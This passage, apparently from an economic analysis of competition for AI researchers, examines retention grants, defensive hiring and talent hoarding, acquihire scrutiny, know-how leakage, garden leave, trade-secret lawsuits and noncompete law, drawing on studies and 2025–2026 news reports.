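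If the average award was $500,000, OpenAI spent $500 million. It had lost ten people to Meta when *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a report on the hiring campaign, was published, so the awards would have cost $50 million for each person who had left. Altman could truthfully tell MacLellan's readers that he would not match individual offers, but OpenAI still had to pay more because of those offers.

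OpenAI's awards did not directly cost Meta anything, but a lab that hires a star should count the raises that the hire causes among its own staff. Suppose it pays $100 million for someone worth $250 million, and 500 existing researchers each get a raise of $100,000 a year for four years. Those raises cost $200 million, so the hire costs $300 million in total and the lab loses $50 million. Keeping the star's pay secret could reduce the cost of the raises, but newspapers tend to report large offers in this market.

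Raises that a lab would have had to give anyway don't count as a cost of a new hire. Once rivals have driven up everyone's pay, one more expensive hire may change little, so the first huge offer is likely to cost a lab more in raises than the tenth. A lab can also limit this cost by giving temporary awards, as OpenAI did, instead of permanent raises.

Large payments do not always keep people. Soft Currency's *The Dangerous Economics of Walk-Away Wealth in the AI Talent War*, a commentary on pay, argues that an employee who has received $50 million may need $60 million to stay, because they no longer depend on the job. Its main example is Google's self-driving car project. Google gave the engineers units in the project and multiplied their value as the team reached technical milestones. Many early members had a multiplier of 16, which turned $500,000 of units into $8 million in cash. Anthony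 Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, received about $120 million.

The team reached the milestones much sooner than Google had expected, and several leaders then left to start companies. They might have left anyway, since investors were eager to back self-driving cars, but the bonuses gave them enough money to leave and little reason to wait. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later replaced the scheme with units that staff could cash in only at set times. Since a retention grant gives people no reason to stay once it has paid out, an AI lab should compare the grant's cost with the months of work it will secure.

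### How innovative companies share their gains

Employers usually keep most of the gain from an innovation when they aren't bidding for stars. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues studied American companies that applied for their first patent between about 2001 and 2011. They compared companies whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar companies whose applications it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent.

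Among the fifth of patent applications with the highest predicted value, an allowance raised a company's surplus (its profit plus its wages) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Workers' earnings rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. People who had worked there since the application gained about 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker. New recruits earned no more than they would have without the patent, and people who left did not keep any raise.

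Inventors' earnings rose by about $16,900 a year, compared with $2,200 for everyone else. But inventors made up only about 9% of these companies' staff, so as a group they received roughly 12 cents of each extra dollar. Kline and colleagues' explanation is that companies gave the raises to keep experienced people they couldn't easily replace. They estimate that replacing one of these people costs about a new recruit's annual earnings.

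In *Winners and Losers*, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at American companies listed on the stock market, which are mostly much larger. When a company's own innovations raised its profit by 1%, its existing workers' earnings rose by about 0.14%. Because 0.14 is a ratio of percentages, the workers' share of each extra dollar of profit depends on how the company's total wages compare with its profit. They would get 14 cents if the two were equal, but only 7 cents if profit were twice wages. The nearest figure from Kline and colleagues is 0.35, which measures the response to surplus instead of profit.

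Both studies probably understate a star's share. The median company in the patent study had 17 employees, and most workers in either study were not choosing between several large offers. Their employers also gave the raises after an innovation succeeded, whereas a star can negotiate over the expected gain in advance. If a researcher worth $250 million to a lab received 30% of that gain, the lab would pay $75 million and keep $175 million. If an equally strong lab was also bidding, the winning lab would have to pay the full $250 million.

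The estimates are more useful for the many good researchers whose work rivals can't easily see. An employer can profit from these researchers' ideas without paying them most of the gain, which is another reason for a lab to develop people who are not yet famous.

The best evidence on stars comes from comparing high earners with other workers. Green and colleagues found that pass-through was two to three times as large for the top 5% of earners in an industry as for the average worker. It was also larger for losses than for gains. When competitors' innovations lowered a company's profit by 1%, its workers' earnings fell by about 0.29%, twice the effect of a 1% gain from the company's own innovations. High earners were again hit hardest, and much of the harm came from people losing their jobs. A famous AI researcher could find another job within days but would lose any unvested shares, and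 the vested ones might be worth much less. That gives a researcher a financial reason to accept a lower offer from the lab that seems most likely to stay ahead.

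## Can it pay to hire a researcher mainly to keep them from a rival?

A company may hire defensively, bidding more for a researcher than their work is worth to it in order to keep a rival from benefiting from that work. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained the logic in 1982 with the example of a monopolist that patents a competing technology before anyone else can.

Suppose a company with no competitors earns $100 million. If a challenger hires a certain researcher and launches a competing product, price competition leaves each company with $40 million. The challenger will therefore pay up to $40 million for the researcher. The established company will pay up to $60 million to keep its earnings from falling to $40 million, even if it has nothing for the researcher to do. In open bidding, it wins at just over $40 million and keeps almost $60 million.

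The established company, bidding defensively, would pay up to $60 million, while the challenger would pay up to $40 million. The researcher therefore gets about $40 million, where a lone bidder might have offered much less. If the challenger had only a one-in-five chance of success, the limits would fall to $12 million for the established company and $8 million for the challenger, and the established company would still win.

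Blocking is profitable here because competition would reduce the two companies' combined profit. If their products were different enough for each company to earn $55 million, the challenger would pay up to $55 million for the researcher and the established company only $45 million. Blocking also fails if the challenger can easily hire someone else. If two equally good researchers were available, the established company would have to pay each about $40 million, or $80 million in all, to protect $60 million in profit.

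No frontier lab has a monopoly in AI models to protect. Google's search engine is closer to the example, since chatbots offer another way to find information.

### When every lab bids defensively

Even without a monopoly, a lab in a close race can have reason to hire a researcher to keep them from a rival. Suppose two equal labs compete for a $1 trillion prize, r is 1, and a star who now works at a university would improve either lab's research by 0.1%. By Tullock's formula, hiring the star raises a lab's chance of winning by 0.025 of a percentage point, which is worth $250 million. If the rival hires the star instead, the lab's chance falls by the same amount. Each lab is choosing between gaining $250 million and losing $250 million, so it will pay up to $500 million.

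If the two labs bid against each other to that limit, the winner pays $500 million for a gain of $250 million. Both labs end up $250 million worse off than if the star had stayed at the university. Neither has misjudged the star, so this is not the winner's curse. A lab that refused to bid would still lose $250 million, and its rival would get the star for less.

| Equal labs in the race | Gain from hiring the star | Loss if a rival does | Most a lab will pay | Each lab's result after bidding |
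|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 million | $250 million | $500 million | loses $250 million |
| 3 | $222 million | $111 million | $333 million | loses $111 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $40 million | $200 million | loses $40 million |
| 10 | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million | loses $10 million |

The earlier limit of $160 million for a lab in a five-way race assumed that the star would otherwise stay out. If the star would otherwise join a rival, the limit rises to $200 million. The extra $40 million is the defensive part, and it shrinks as more labs enter the race, because the loss from a rival's improvement is spread across more labs. Each lab would also lose less to a rival's hire if the star's work increased the prize as well as the rival's chance of winning it.

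### Buying a team that would do better elsewhere

Defensive bidding can also put people in the wrong job. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) models two equal companies that might acquihire a start-up. The start-up is in an unrelated market, so neither company buys it to remove a competitor.

Suppose each company makes $100 million in profit and the start-up is worth $20 million on its own. If a company that suits the start-up's team buys it, the buyer's profit rises to $140 million and its rival's falls to $60 million. If the buyer suits the team badly, its profit rises to only $110 million and its rival's falls to $85 million.

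If a badly suited company discovers the start-up first, it can buy it for $20 million and gain $10 million, a net loss of $10 million. But if it doesn't buy and the rival turns out to suit the team well, the rival will buy and the first company will lose $40 million. It should therefore buy if

chance that the rival suits the team ≥ loss on the deal ÷ loss if a well-suited rival buys

which here is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Benkert and colleagues call the result talent hoarding, meaning that a company employs people who would be more productive elsewhere. A company that had bought a patent for this reason could license it to the rival that could use it better. It doesn't own its employees, so it can't sell them on.

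Hoarding is less likely when both companies know about the team and bid at the same time. In the example, the well-suited company would pay up to $55 million to earn $140 million instead of $85 million. The badly suited one would pay up to $50 million to earn $110 million instead of $60 million. The well-suited company therefore wins the team, but pays about $50 million for a start-up worth $20 million. Established AI stars are in this position because every lab knows who they are, so defensive bids probably raise their pay more often than they put them in the wrong lab.

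Benkert and colleagues also find less hoarding when the start-up's owners can bargain for a large share of the gain, and none when very many companies compete. Hoarding is most likely when a dominant company faces a challenger, because the dominant company has more to lose and can apply the team's work to more customers.

### Making researchers expensive for newcomers

A company can also protect itself by driving up the pay of researchers in general. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) describes an established company that hires so many researchers that their pay rises throughout the industry. Some start-ups then never begin because they can no longer expect to make a profit.

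A company that raises pay to deter start-ups has to pay its own researchers more too. Suppose it employs 1,000 of them and has $20 billion in profit at risk. Raising their pay by $100,000 each costs $100 million. If that deters enough start-ups to cut the company's risk of being displaced by one percentage point, it saves $200 million on average. A company with 3,000 researchers and the same profit at risk would pay $300 million for the same reduction in risk, and would do better to hold pay down.

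For a given profit, then, companies with fewer researchers have more reason to hire defensively. In the model, the motive to block rivals is also more likely to outweigh the motive to save on pay when new ideas bring only small improvements, when entering the market is expensive, and when many potential start-ups are close to breaking even.

Hiring researchers to keep them from a rival works best if higher pay attracts few new researchers. Using US patent records, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in the value of patents in a field increased the number of inventors working in it by only 0.14% within a year. The increase was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% from 1996 to 2019. The increase over ten years was larger, since students can choose a different field, but still mostly below 0.3%. A company that suddenly hires many more researchers must therefore take most of them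 from other employers.

In a fuller version of the model fitted to American data, the defensive motive dominated. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026) emphasises the opposite force, in which large employers hold down inventors' pay by hiring fewer of them. Several well-funded labs bid openly for AI stars, so no single employer can do much to hold down their pay.

High pay is unlikely to drive a frontier lab out of the market. Anthropic spends far more on computing than on staff, and a rival that can afford the computing can probably afford more expensive researchers. Small start-ups are easier to deter because pay is a larger part of their budgets.

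### Inventors who joined large companies

In a more extreme version of the theory, a company hires an inventor and deliberately leaves their idea unused. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) explains when this would make sense. Suppose an established company earns $100 million from its product. An inventor's idea would raise that to $120 million but cost $50 million to put into practice. A start-up with no existing product would use the idea and make $70 million. The established company would also make $70 million by using it, so it prefers to leave the idea unused and keep its $100 million. It can therefore offer the inventor more than the start-up can.

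If the idea cost less than $20 million, the established company would use it. A lab is most likely to shelve improvements that are expensive relative to what they add, so it would have little reason to shelve a cheap change that made its models much better.

Akcigit and Goldschlag tested the theory with the job histories of over 760,000 American inventors from 2000 to 2016. They compared inventors who joined companies that were more than 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees to inventors who joined companies no more than five years old. They matched inventors of similar age in the same sector whose earnings or patent records had been similar over the previous four years.

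After the move, inventors at the established companies earned 12.6% more than their counterparts at young ones. They filed about 6% fewer successful patent applications, and each application received about 11% fewer citations. They also cited their own employers' patents more often, which suggests that their work was more incremental.

The results fit the theory, but Akcigit and Goldschlag do not present them as proof of cause and effect. Inventors who choose large companies may want different things from their work than other inventors do, and a company can use an invention without patenting it. Patents are an especially poor guide to the work of secretive AI labs. The inventors at established companies still produced roughly nine-tenths as much as other inventors, so few of them can have been idle.

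### Do AI companies keep researchers idle?

Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown applied the idea to AI in *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation* (2025). They argue that large companies sometimes recruit and keep leading researchers so that rivals can't hire them, and that society loses the discoveries the researchers would have made elsewhere.

*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) examines software companies after the US Supreme Court weakened their patent protection. A company with weaker patent protection has more reason to keep people from using their knowledge at a rival. Choo reports that net hiring at the affected companies rose by 0.31 percentage points a month, or about three more people per 1,000 employees, mainly because fewer people left.

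The International Center for Law and Economics, an American policy research group, replied in Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* that the data show only that companies kept more skilled staff. Wu and Qian's claims about idle researchers, blocked rivals and lost discoveries come from their model's assumptions. The group argued that keeping these staff could simply be good management.

Choo, who is more sympathetic to concerns about hoarding, agrees that the result does not show idleness. The court's decision may also have changed how profitable the companies' own projects were. Choo suggests comparing companies whose researchers are in equal demand elsewhere but which differ in how well they can support research. If those with less funding and equipment kept more people without starting more projects, that would be evidence of hoarding. The test would need internal records of budgets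 and assignments. Even with those records, it would not show that a rival had lost an innovation unless the rival had a workable project for the same people.

The critics are right that nobody has shown large-scale idleness, but a company can hire defensively and still give everyone useful work. In the two-lab race, the star does useful research full time, yet half of the $500 million limit comes from keeping them away from the rival. Evidence that star researchers are busy would therefore count against the charge of waste, but it wouldn't rule out a defensive motive.

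### Garden leave

Some AI researchers are paid not to work during garden leave, when a departing employee stays on the payroll for a time but can't start another job. Google's AI lab DeepMind has used noncompete clauses to keep people, especially those who worked on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they quit, according to press reports and former employees cited in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers face a full year of paid leave. One former employee called that "forever in AI" and doubted that anyone would hire a person who couldn't start for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, has publicly criticised the practice.

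Where the law allows it, garden leave is a much cheaper way to block a rival than outbidding it. A company that pays a researcher $10 million a year can delay their move by a year for $10 million, which it spends only if they resign. Matching a $100 million offer would cost ten times as much. Because followers catch up so quickly, the delay could also make much of the researcher's technical knowledge out of date, though their judgement would lose less of its value. An outsider cannot tell from the leave whether the company mainly wants to protect its secrets or to deprive a rival of talent.

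Wu and Qian recommend limits on garden leave, but the practice has not prevented a steady loss of staff at DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported Zeki data showing that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from about 12.

Even a very expensive hire may keep a researcher from rivals only briefly. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Fortune (2025) put the cost of the deal, which also brought in several of his colleagues, at $2 billion. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini but left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Google had his work and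 kept him from its rivals for about two years.

### Acquihires and competition law

A company that hires a whole start-up team may also have to deal with competition authorities. In the United States, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026). Companies often assume that a licence combined with job offers does not count as a merger, so regulators may learn of such a deal only after it closes.

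In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies use acquihires to avoid merger review (*US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). The same week, commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could investigate even when nobody had filed a notice (*Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, Bloomberg, 2026). In March, the agency's top antitrust official said some of these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (*FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, Koenig, 2026).

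The FTC also worries about large companies absorbing start-ups that might have become competitors, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Benkert and colleagues' model suggests that an acquihire can waste talent even when the start-up would never have competed with the buyer. They still think acquihires may need less scrutiny than ordinary mergers, because hoarding occurs only under certain conditions. They note that the UK's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI start-up Inflection as a merger.

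By June 2026 the FTC had become better at finding acquihires before they closed, Ferguson told MLex (2026), but it was still studying whether existing law was enough to address them. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal have urged the authorities to block or reverse any acquihires that break the law, according to the American Action Forum. Reversing one would be difficult because, although a court can order a company to sell a business it has bought, it can't make researchers go back to their old start-up.

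## What happens when know-how leaves with the researcher?

A lab that hires a researcher from a rival gets both the person's future ideas and what they learned from experiments the rival paid for. The race argument is mostly about future ideas, but existing knowledge can be valuable too, because labs rarely publish their failures. Someone who knows that three promising methods don't work at full scale can save a new employer the cost of trying them.

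Chinese companies compete hard for this knowledge, according to 华尔街见闻. Researchers there talk about a model's "recipe", meaning choices such as its size, data mix and training method, which are very expensive to test. One recruiter thinks only 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining project. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, where he had led pretraining of models that handle images as well as text, for at least 10 million yuan a year. The article credits him with quick progress that led to ByteDance's successful video model Seedance, though his contribution is hard to verify because many other people worked on the model.

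A lab can buy a rival's know-how by hiring its researchers. But rivals can hire the lab's staff too, which makes the lab's own new ideas less profitable.

### What an exclusive idea is worth

Suppose a discovery gives a lab an edge over its rivals that is worth v a year in profit. If the edge shrinks steadily as others learn about it, its total value today is

v / (ρ + λ)

ρ is the discount rate, and λ is the leak rate, the speed at which the edge shrinks. λ equals 0.69 divided by the edge's half-life, the number of years it takes to lose half its yearly value. The table uses assumed values of $100 million for v and 10% for ρ.

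| Half-life of the edge | Leak rate λ | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaks | 0 | $1 billion |
| 5 years | 0.14 | $419 million |
| 2 years | 0.35 | $224 million |
| 1 year | 0.69 | $126 million |
| 6 months | 1.39 | $67 million |
| 3 months | 2.77 | $35 million |

A discovery whose edge has a half-life of six months is worth only a fifteenth as much as one that never leaks. Nobody has measured the half-life of a typical discovery, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the short half-lives in the lower rows are more realistic than the long ones in the upper rows.

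Leak rates from different causes add up. If publication and imitation alone would give an edge a half-life of a year, and departing staff leak it equally fast, the half-life is six months. Stopping every departure would raise the value of the edge from $67 million to $126 million, which is still far less than $1 billion.

Leakage matters less if the race will end soon. A lab that needs to be ahead for only a few months to win a lasting prize can lose its edge afterwards and still keep the prize. If the labs have to keep racing, a star who makes one such discovery a year creates $67 million of value each year, so the lab needs the star to keep having ideas.

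### What a rival's know-how is worth

The same formula shows what a follower would pay to learn the secret. If a rival's technique would earn the follower $100 million a year but would otherwise leak to it slowly, with a half-life of six months, learning the technique immediately is worth up to $67 million. If the technique would otherwise never leak, learning it is worth up to $1 billion. A lab that guards its secrets well therefore makes its staff more attractive to rivals.

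The follower could also repeat the experiments. If that would cost $30 million and take a month, the follower should pay no more than about $38 million for someone who already knows the results. The price falls further if many people know them. If 50 people know a recipe, the follower needs to hire only one of them and can choose whoever asks for the least. Existing knowledge can therefore justify $100 million only for the few people who know how the whole model was built, or who know something that almost nobody else does.

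### Do researchers pay for what they learn?

A lab need not lose money by training people who later leave, because people will accept lower pay for a job that teaches them something valuable. Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan analysed contracts with this trade-off in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of "Rival" Enterprises* (1983).

Suppose a newcomer could earn $1 million a year for two years at a company where they would learn nothing new. At a frontier lab, they would learn methods that make them worth $1.6 million to a rival in the second year. Ignoring interest, they would earn the same total at the lab if it paid them $400,000 in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. The $600,000 the lab saves in the first year covers the extra $600,000 it has to pay in the second to keep them.

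Researchers should then leave only when the move increases the two companies' combined profit. If a departure would cost the lab $3 million and bring the rival $2 million, the lab can afford to outbid the rival. If the rival would gain $4 million, it can outbid the lab, and the researcher gets a raise of at least $3 million. Applicants who expect such a raise will accept even lower starting pay, which compensates the lab for the risk of losing them.

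In *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (2005), Jarle Moen found that technical staff in Norway at companies that did a lot of research earned less early in their careers and more later on. He concluded that workers pay, through lower early wages, for at least some of the knowledge they take with them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same pattern could arise if companies simply postpone pay to discourage people from leaving.

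The theory becomes unrealistic when the knowledge is worth tens of millions of dollars. If a year at a lab would raise a newcomer's later pay by $20 million, and they could earn $1 million elsewhere that year, they should be willing to pay the lab $19 million to work there. Hardly anyone could afford that, just as new actors can't afford to pay for their first film role.

Newcomers with high starting pay may still be giving up wages to learn, because they might have earned even more somewhere that taught them less. 华尔街见闻 reports that many young Chinese researchers care more about "leverage" than immediate cash. They choose start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek because a central role in training a leading model will bring them better offers later, which is the trade Pakes and Nitzan described.

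Established stars could afford to accept lower pay in exchange for learning, since someone on $50 million a year can give up $10 million. But labs hire them largely for what they already know, so their colleagues often do the learning. If 200 colleagues each accepted $50,000 a year less for the chance to work with a star, the lab would save $10 million a year, which could offset part of the raises that a star's arrival causes.

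The theory also assumes that both sides can foresee later offers. People who joined AI labs in 2021 could hardly have expected rivals to offer $100 million in 2025, so they can't have accepted lower pay in exchange for the chance of such an offer. The labs that trained them had to raise their pay or lose them, without having saved on their wages earlier.

### What studies of AI staff moves have found

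AI staff seem to bring useful knowledge with them, but the measured benefit to an average employer is small. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched the job titles and descriptions in 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms, and identified about 1.2 million AI workers. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they found the employers it had hired AI staff from in the previous five years and measured the share of those employers' workforces that did AI work. They then compared sales among companies in the same industry, controlling for materials, capital and staff, including each company's own AI staff.

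A company's sales are estimated to be about 0.35% higher when the employers it hires from have twice the share of AI workers. For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is $35 million a year. Earlier studies found an effect four to six times as large for ordinary IT staff. But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit per worker is two to three times as large for AI hiring.

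Successful companies may find it easier to recruit from AI-heavy employers. To address this, the economists used differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompete agreements. These differences affect whom a company can hire but should not directly affect its sales. The effect was again positive, though the economists trust only its direction, not its size.

They also found that the gains came mainly from hiring people from companies with flat hierarchies. However, they measured flatness by dividing a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, with a maximum of 12 levels. By this measure, a company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels is far flatter than a start-up with 50 employees and four levels. The result may partly show that it helps to hire from large companies.

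*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how investors value companies that attract AI staff. The researchers used 535 million job records to follow moves among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from companies that themselves attract many AI workers from other important employers.

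A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after allowing for its assets and workforce size. Li and colleagues also followed 136 companies whose ranking had jumped. Over the next few years, these companies were worth about 10% more than similar ones, though the estimate is imprecise. Their revenue also rose, but the evidence for higher profit was weak. Good prospects may have attracted both the researchers and the investors, so the result does not prove that the new staff made the companies more valuable.

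The study also found that leading companies' positions were insecure. By 2022 the top tenth of companies received 73% of the AI workers who moved, up from 56% in 2010. Yet in an average year, more than a quarter of the American companies in the top tenth by PageRank score dropped out of it. In the equivalent ranking for other workers, fewer than a tenth of companies did.

Neither study traced specific know-how from one company to another. Both measured gains only for listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and mostly covered ordinary AI staff before the offers of $100 million began.

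### Google and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer's career shows how know-how can leave a company through both published research and departing researchers. He joined Google in 2000 and worked on its search engine's spelling correction before turning to language models (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). In 2017 he and his colleagues published the transformer paper, which let every rival use the design. Google then decided not to push ahead with a chatbot that Shazeer and fellow researcher Daniel De Freitas had promoted internally. The two researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, according to Quartz.

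Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024 through a deal with Character.AI that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, though some accounts say $2 billion. The money covered more than Shazeer's pay. Quartz reports that Google also got a licence to use Character.AI's technology, and The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* says that a team of his researchers came with him. The licence probably gave Google little advantage because it was non-exclusive, and Character.AI, which remained a separate company, could license the same technology to others.

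Shazeer co-led Gemini until he left for OpenAI in June 2026, so the deal cost Google over $120 million for each of his 22 months there. If the prize was worth $1 trillion, the deal would still have paid off if it raised Google's chance of winning by 0.27 percentage points. By Tullock's formula with r = 1, a lab with a 20% chance would need about 1.7% more effective research to gain that much. That seems possible for a co-leader of Gemini and a whole team, but nobody can tell what Gemini would have been like without them.

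When Shazeer left, Google kept the improvements he had made to Gemini, the licence and any of his team who stayed, so it did not lose everything it had paid for. The Next Web concludes that money buys "presence but not permanence", but he stayed for 22 months, which is a long time compared with how quickly most know-how in this industry loses its value.

*Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Shazeer to research methods of building models. He would have known a great deal about which experiments had worked for Gemini, though he had no right to share Google's secrets. If that knowledge has a half-life of six months, it had lost half its value by December 2026. His judgement and his experience of running enormous experiments, which Axios lists among the things top researchers offer beyond their papers and code, will last longer.

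Google lost several other leading researchers that summer. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer announced his own departure. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power. Alphabet will get a share of the profit if the founders' ideas succeed, but it will not get one from Shazeer's work at OpenAI.

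On the day Dean's departure became public, Demis Hassabis also gave up daily management of Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5%. We can't tell how much of that fall was due to the loss of know-how. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was already months late, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* mentions that several employees had resigned over a deal with the Pentagon. Google released its Gemini 4 models that autumn, although much of the work on them probably predated the departures.

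### Vesting and secrecy

A lab can pay researchers to stay, but their know-how loses value every month. Suppose a researcher could immediately give a rival an edge worth $100 million a year, and that the value of this edge halves every year. Keeping the researcher for one year protects $69 million, a second year protects $31 million, and a third protects $14 million. If the lab only wants to protect existing know-how, stock that vests evenly over four years therefore pays too little at first and too much later. Even vesting makes more sense if the lab also wants the researcher's future ideas.

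An investor told 华尔街见闻 that stock options can hold staff whom a competitor might hire, but not those who really want to found a company. ByteDance's model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025. ByteDance now gives its AI staff shares linked to Doubao at a stated price and offers to buy the shares back.

Labs can also limit what each person knows. If a recipe has five parts and each researcher knows only one, a rival has to hire five people to get all of it. But researchers who don't know about each other's work can't easily combine ideas or notice mistakes, and they may repeat experiments that have already failed. A lab that relies on a star to choose its experiments has to tell the star almost everything.

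ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in some of its most important research areas, an employee said, so that if a competitor hires one entire team, the other can carry on. But this does not keep the know-how secret, because twice as many people have it.

Know-how can also leak before anyone changes jobs. According to 华尔街见闻, some researchers describe their team's methods to competitors in job interviews, which have become the most common source of leaks. A company could learn a lot by interviewing a rival's researchers, even if it hired none of them.

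### Trade-secret suits

Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, meaning valuable information they have taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies are increasingly doing so, partly because other legal protection for AI technology is weak (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). But a researcher's general skill is not a trade secret, and a company that sues has to show that a rival did more than hire its staff.

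Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired its engineers to obtain secrets including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend it. She found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which does not break the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

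OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay over $1 million of its legal costs. xAI has appealed, arguing in August that the decision sets "an impossibly high bar" for such claims (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)). If the decision stands, labs will have considerable freedom to ask recruits about their previous work.

Even a company with good grounds for complaint would struggle to prove that a rival had used its secret. It would have to show that a particular stolen file or method shaped the rival's model, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A finished model consists of billions of numbers, which reveal little about the experiments behind it.

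Suing the individual can be more effective. In 2025 Judge Lin temporarily barred Xuechen Li, the former xAI engineer at the centre of the case, from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI. The order was to last until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information (Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025)). It would be almost impossible to do research at OpenAI under such an order.

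Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets, and *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) describes both sides' filings. Apple claims that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple executive, asked Apple employees to bring components to job interviews, and that another former employee, Chang Liu, kept his work laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations. Downloaded files and missing components are easier to trace than what a researcher remembers about an experiment, so Apple may have a better chance than xAI did.

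On 27 November OpenAI countersued Apple. It alleges that a man who worked at OpenAI for six months took confidential documents when he returned to Apple. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's secrets and says that OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI, and that OpenAI accuses Apple of trying to intimidate others into staying. Whatever Apple's aim, a lawsuit can discourage departures even if it fails, because few engineers want to be sued.

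Some companies that sue get results. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred a company that supplies data services to AI developers from using information it allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee (Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026)). In 2018 Uber paid about $245 million to settle a suit by Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo had accused Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who received about $120 million from that project, of taking its files before he joined Uber.

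But courts are slow compared with AI research. If a secret has a half-life of six months and a case takes two years, only a sixteenth of the original edge is left by judgment. Damages can compensate the lab that owned the secret only if it can prove what the rival did and how much money the lab lost as a result. An AI lab therefore gains more from an early court order than from winning the case later.

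### Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement would protect know-how more reliably than a lawsuit, because the former employer does not have to prove that anyone used a secret. Suppose again that a departing researcher could give a rival an edge worth $100 million a year, this time with a half-life of six months. A noncompete that delayed the move by one year would protect $52 million of the edge's $67 million value.

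California, where most of the leading American AI labs have their headquarters, voids almost all employee noncompetes, even those signed in other states. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the ban made computer workers change jobs more often and helped Silicon Valley grow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore hire one another's researchers without waiting for a noncompete to expire.

Rules vary across the rest of the United States. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban most noncompetes, while many other states enforce reasonable ones. Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows restrictions of up to four years for some highly paid employees. The FTC adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

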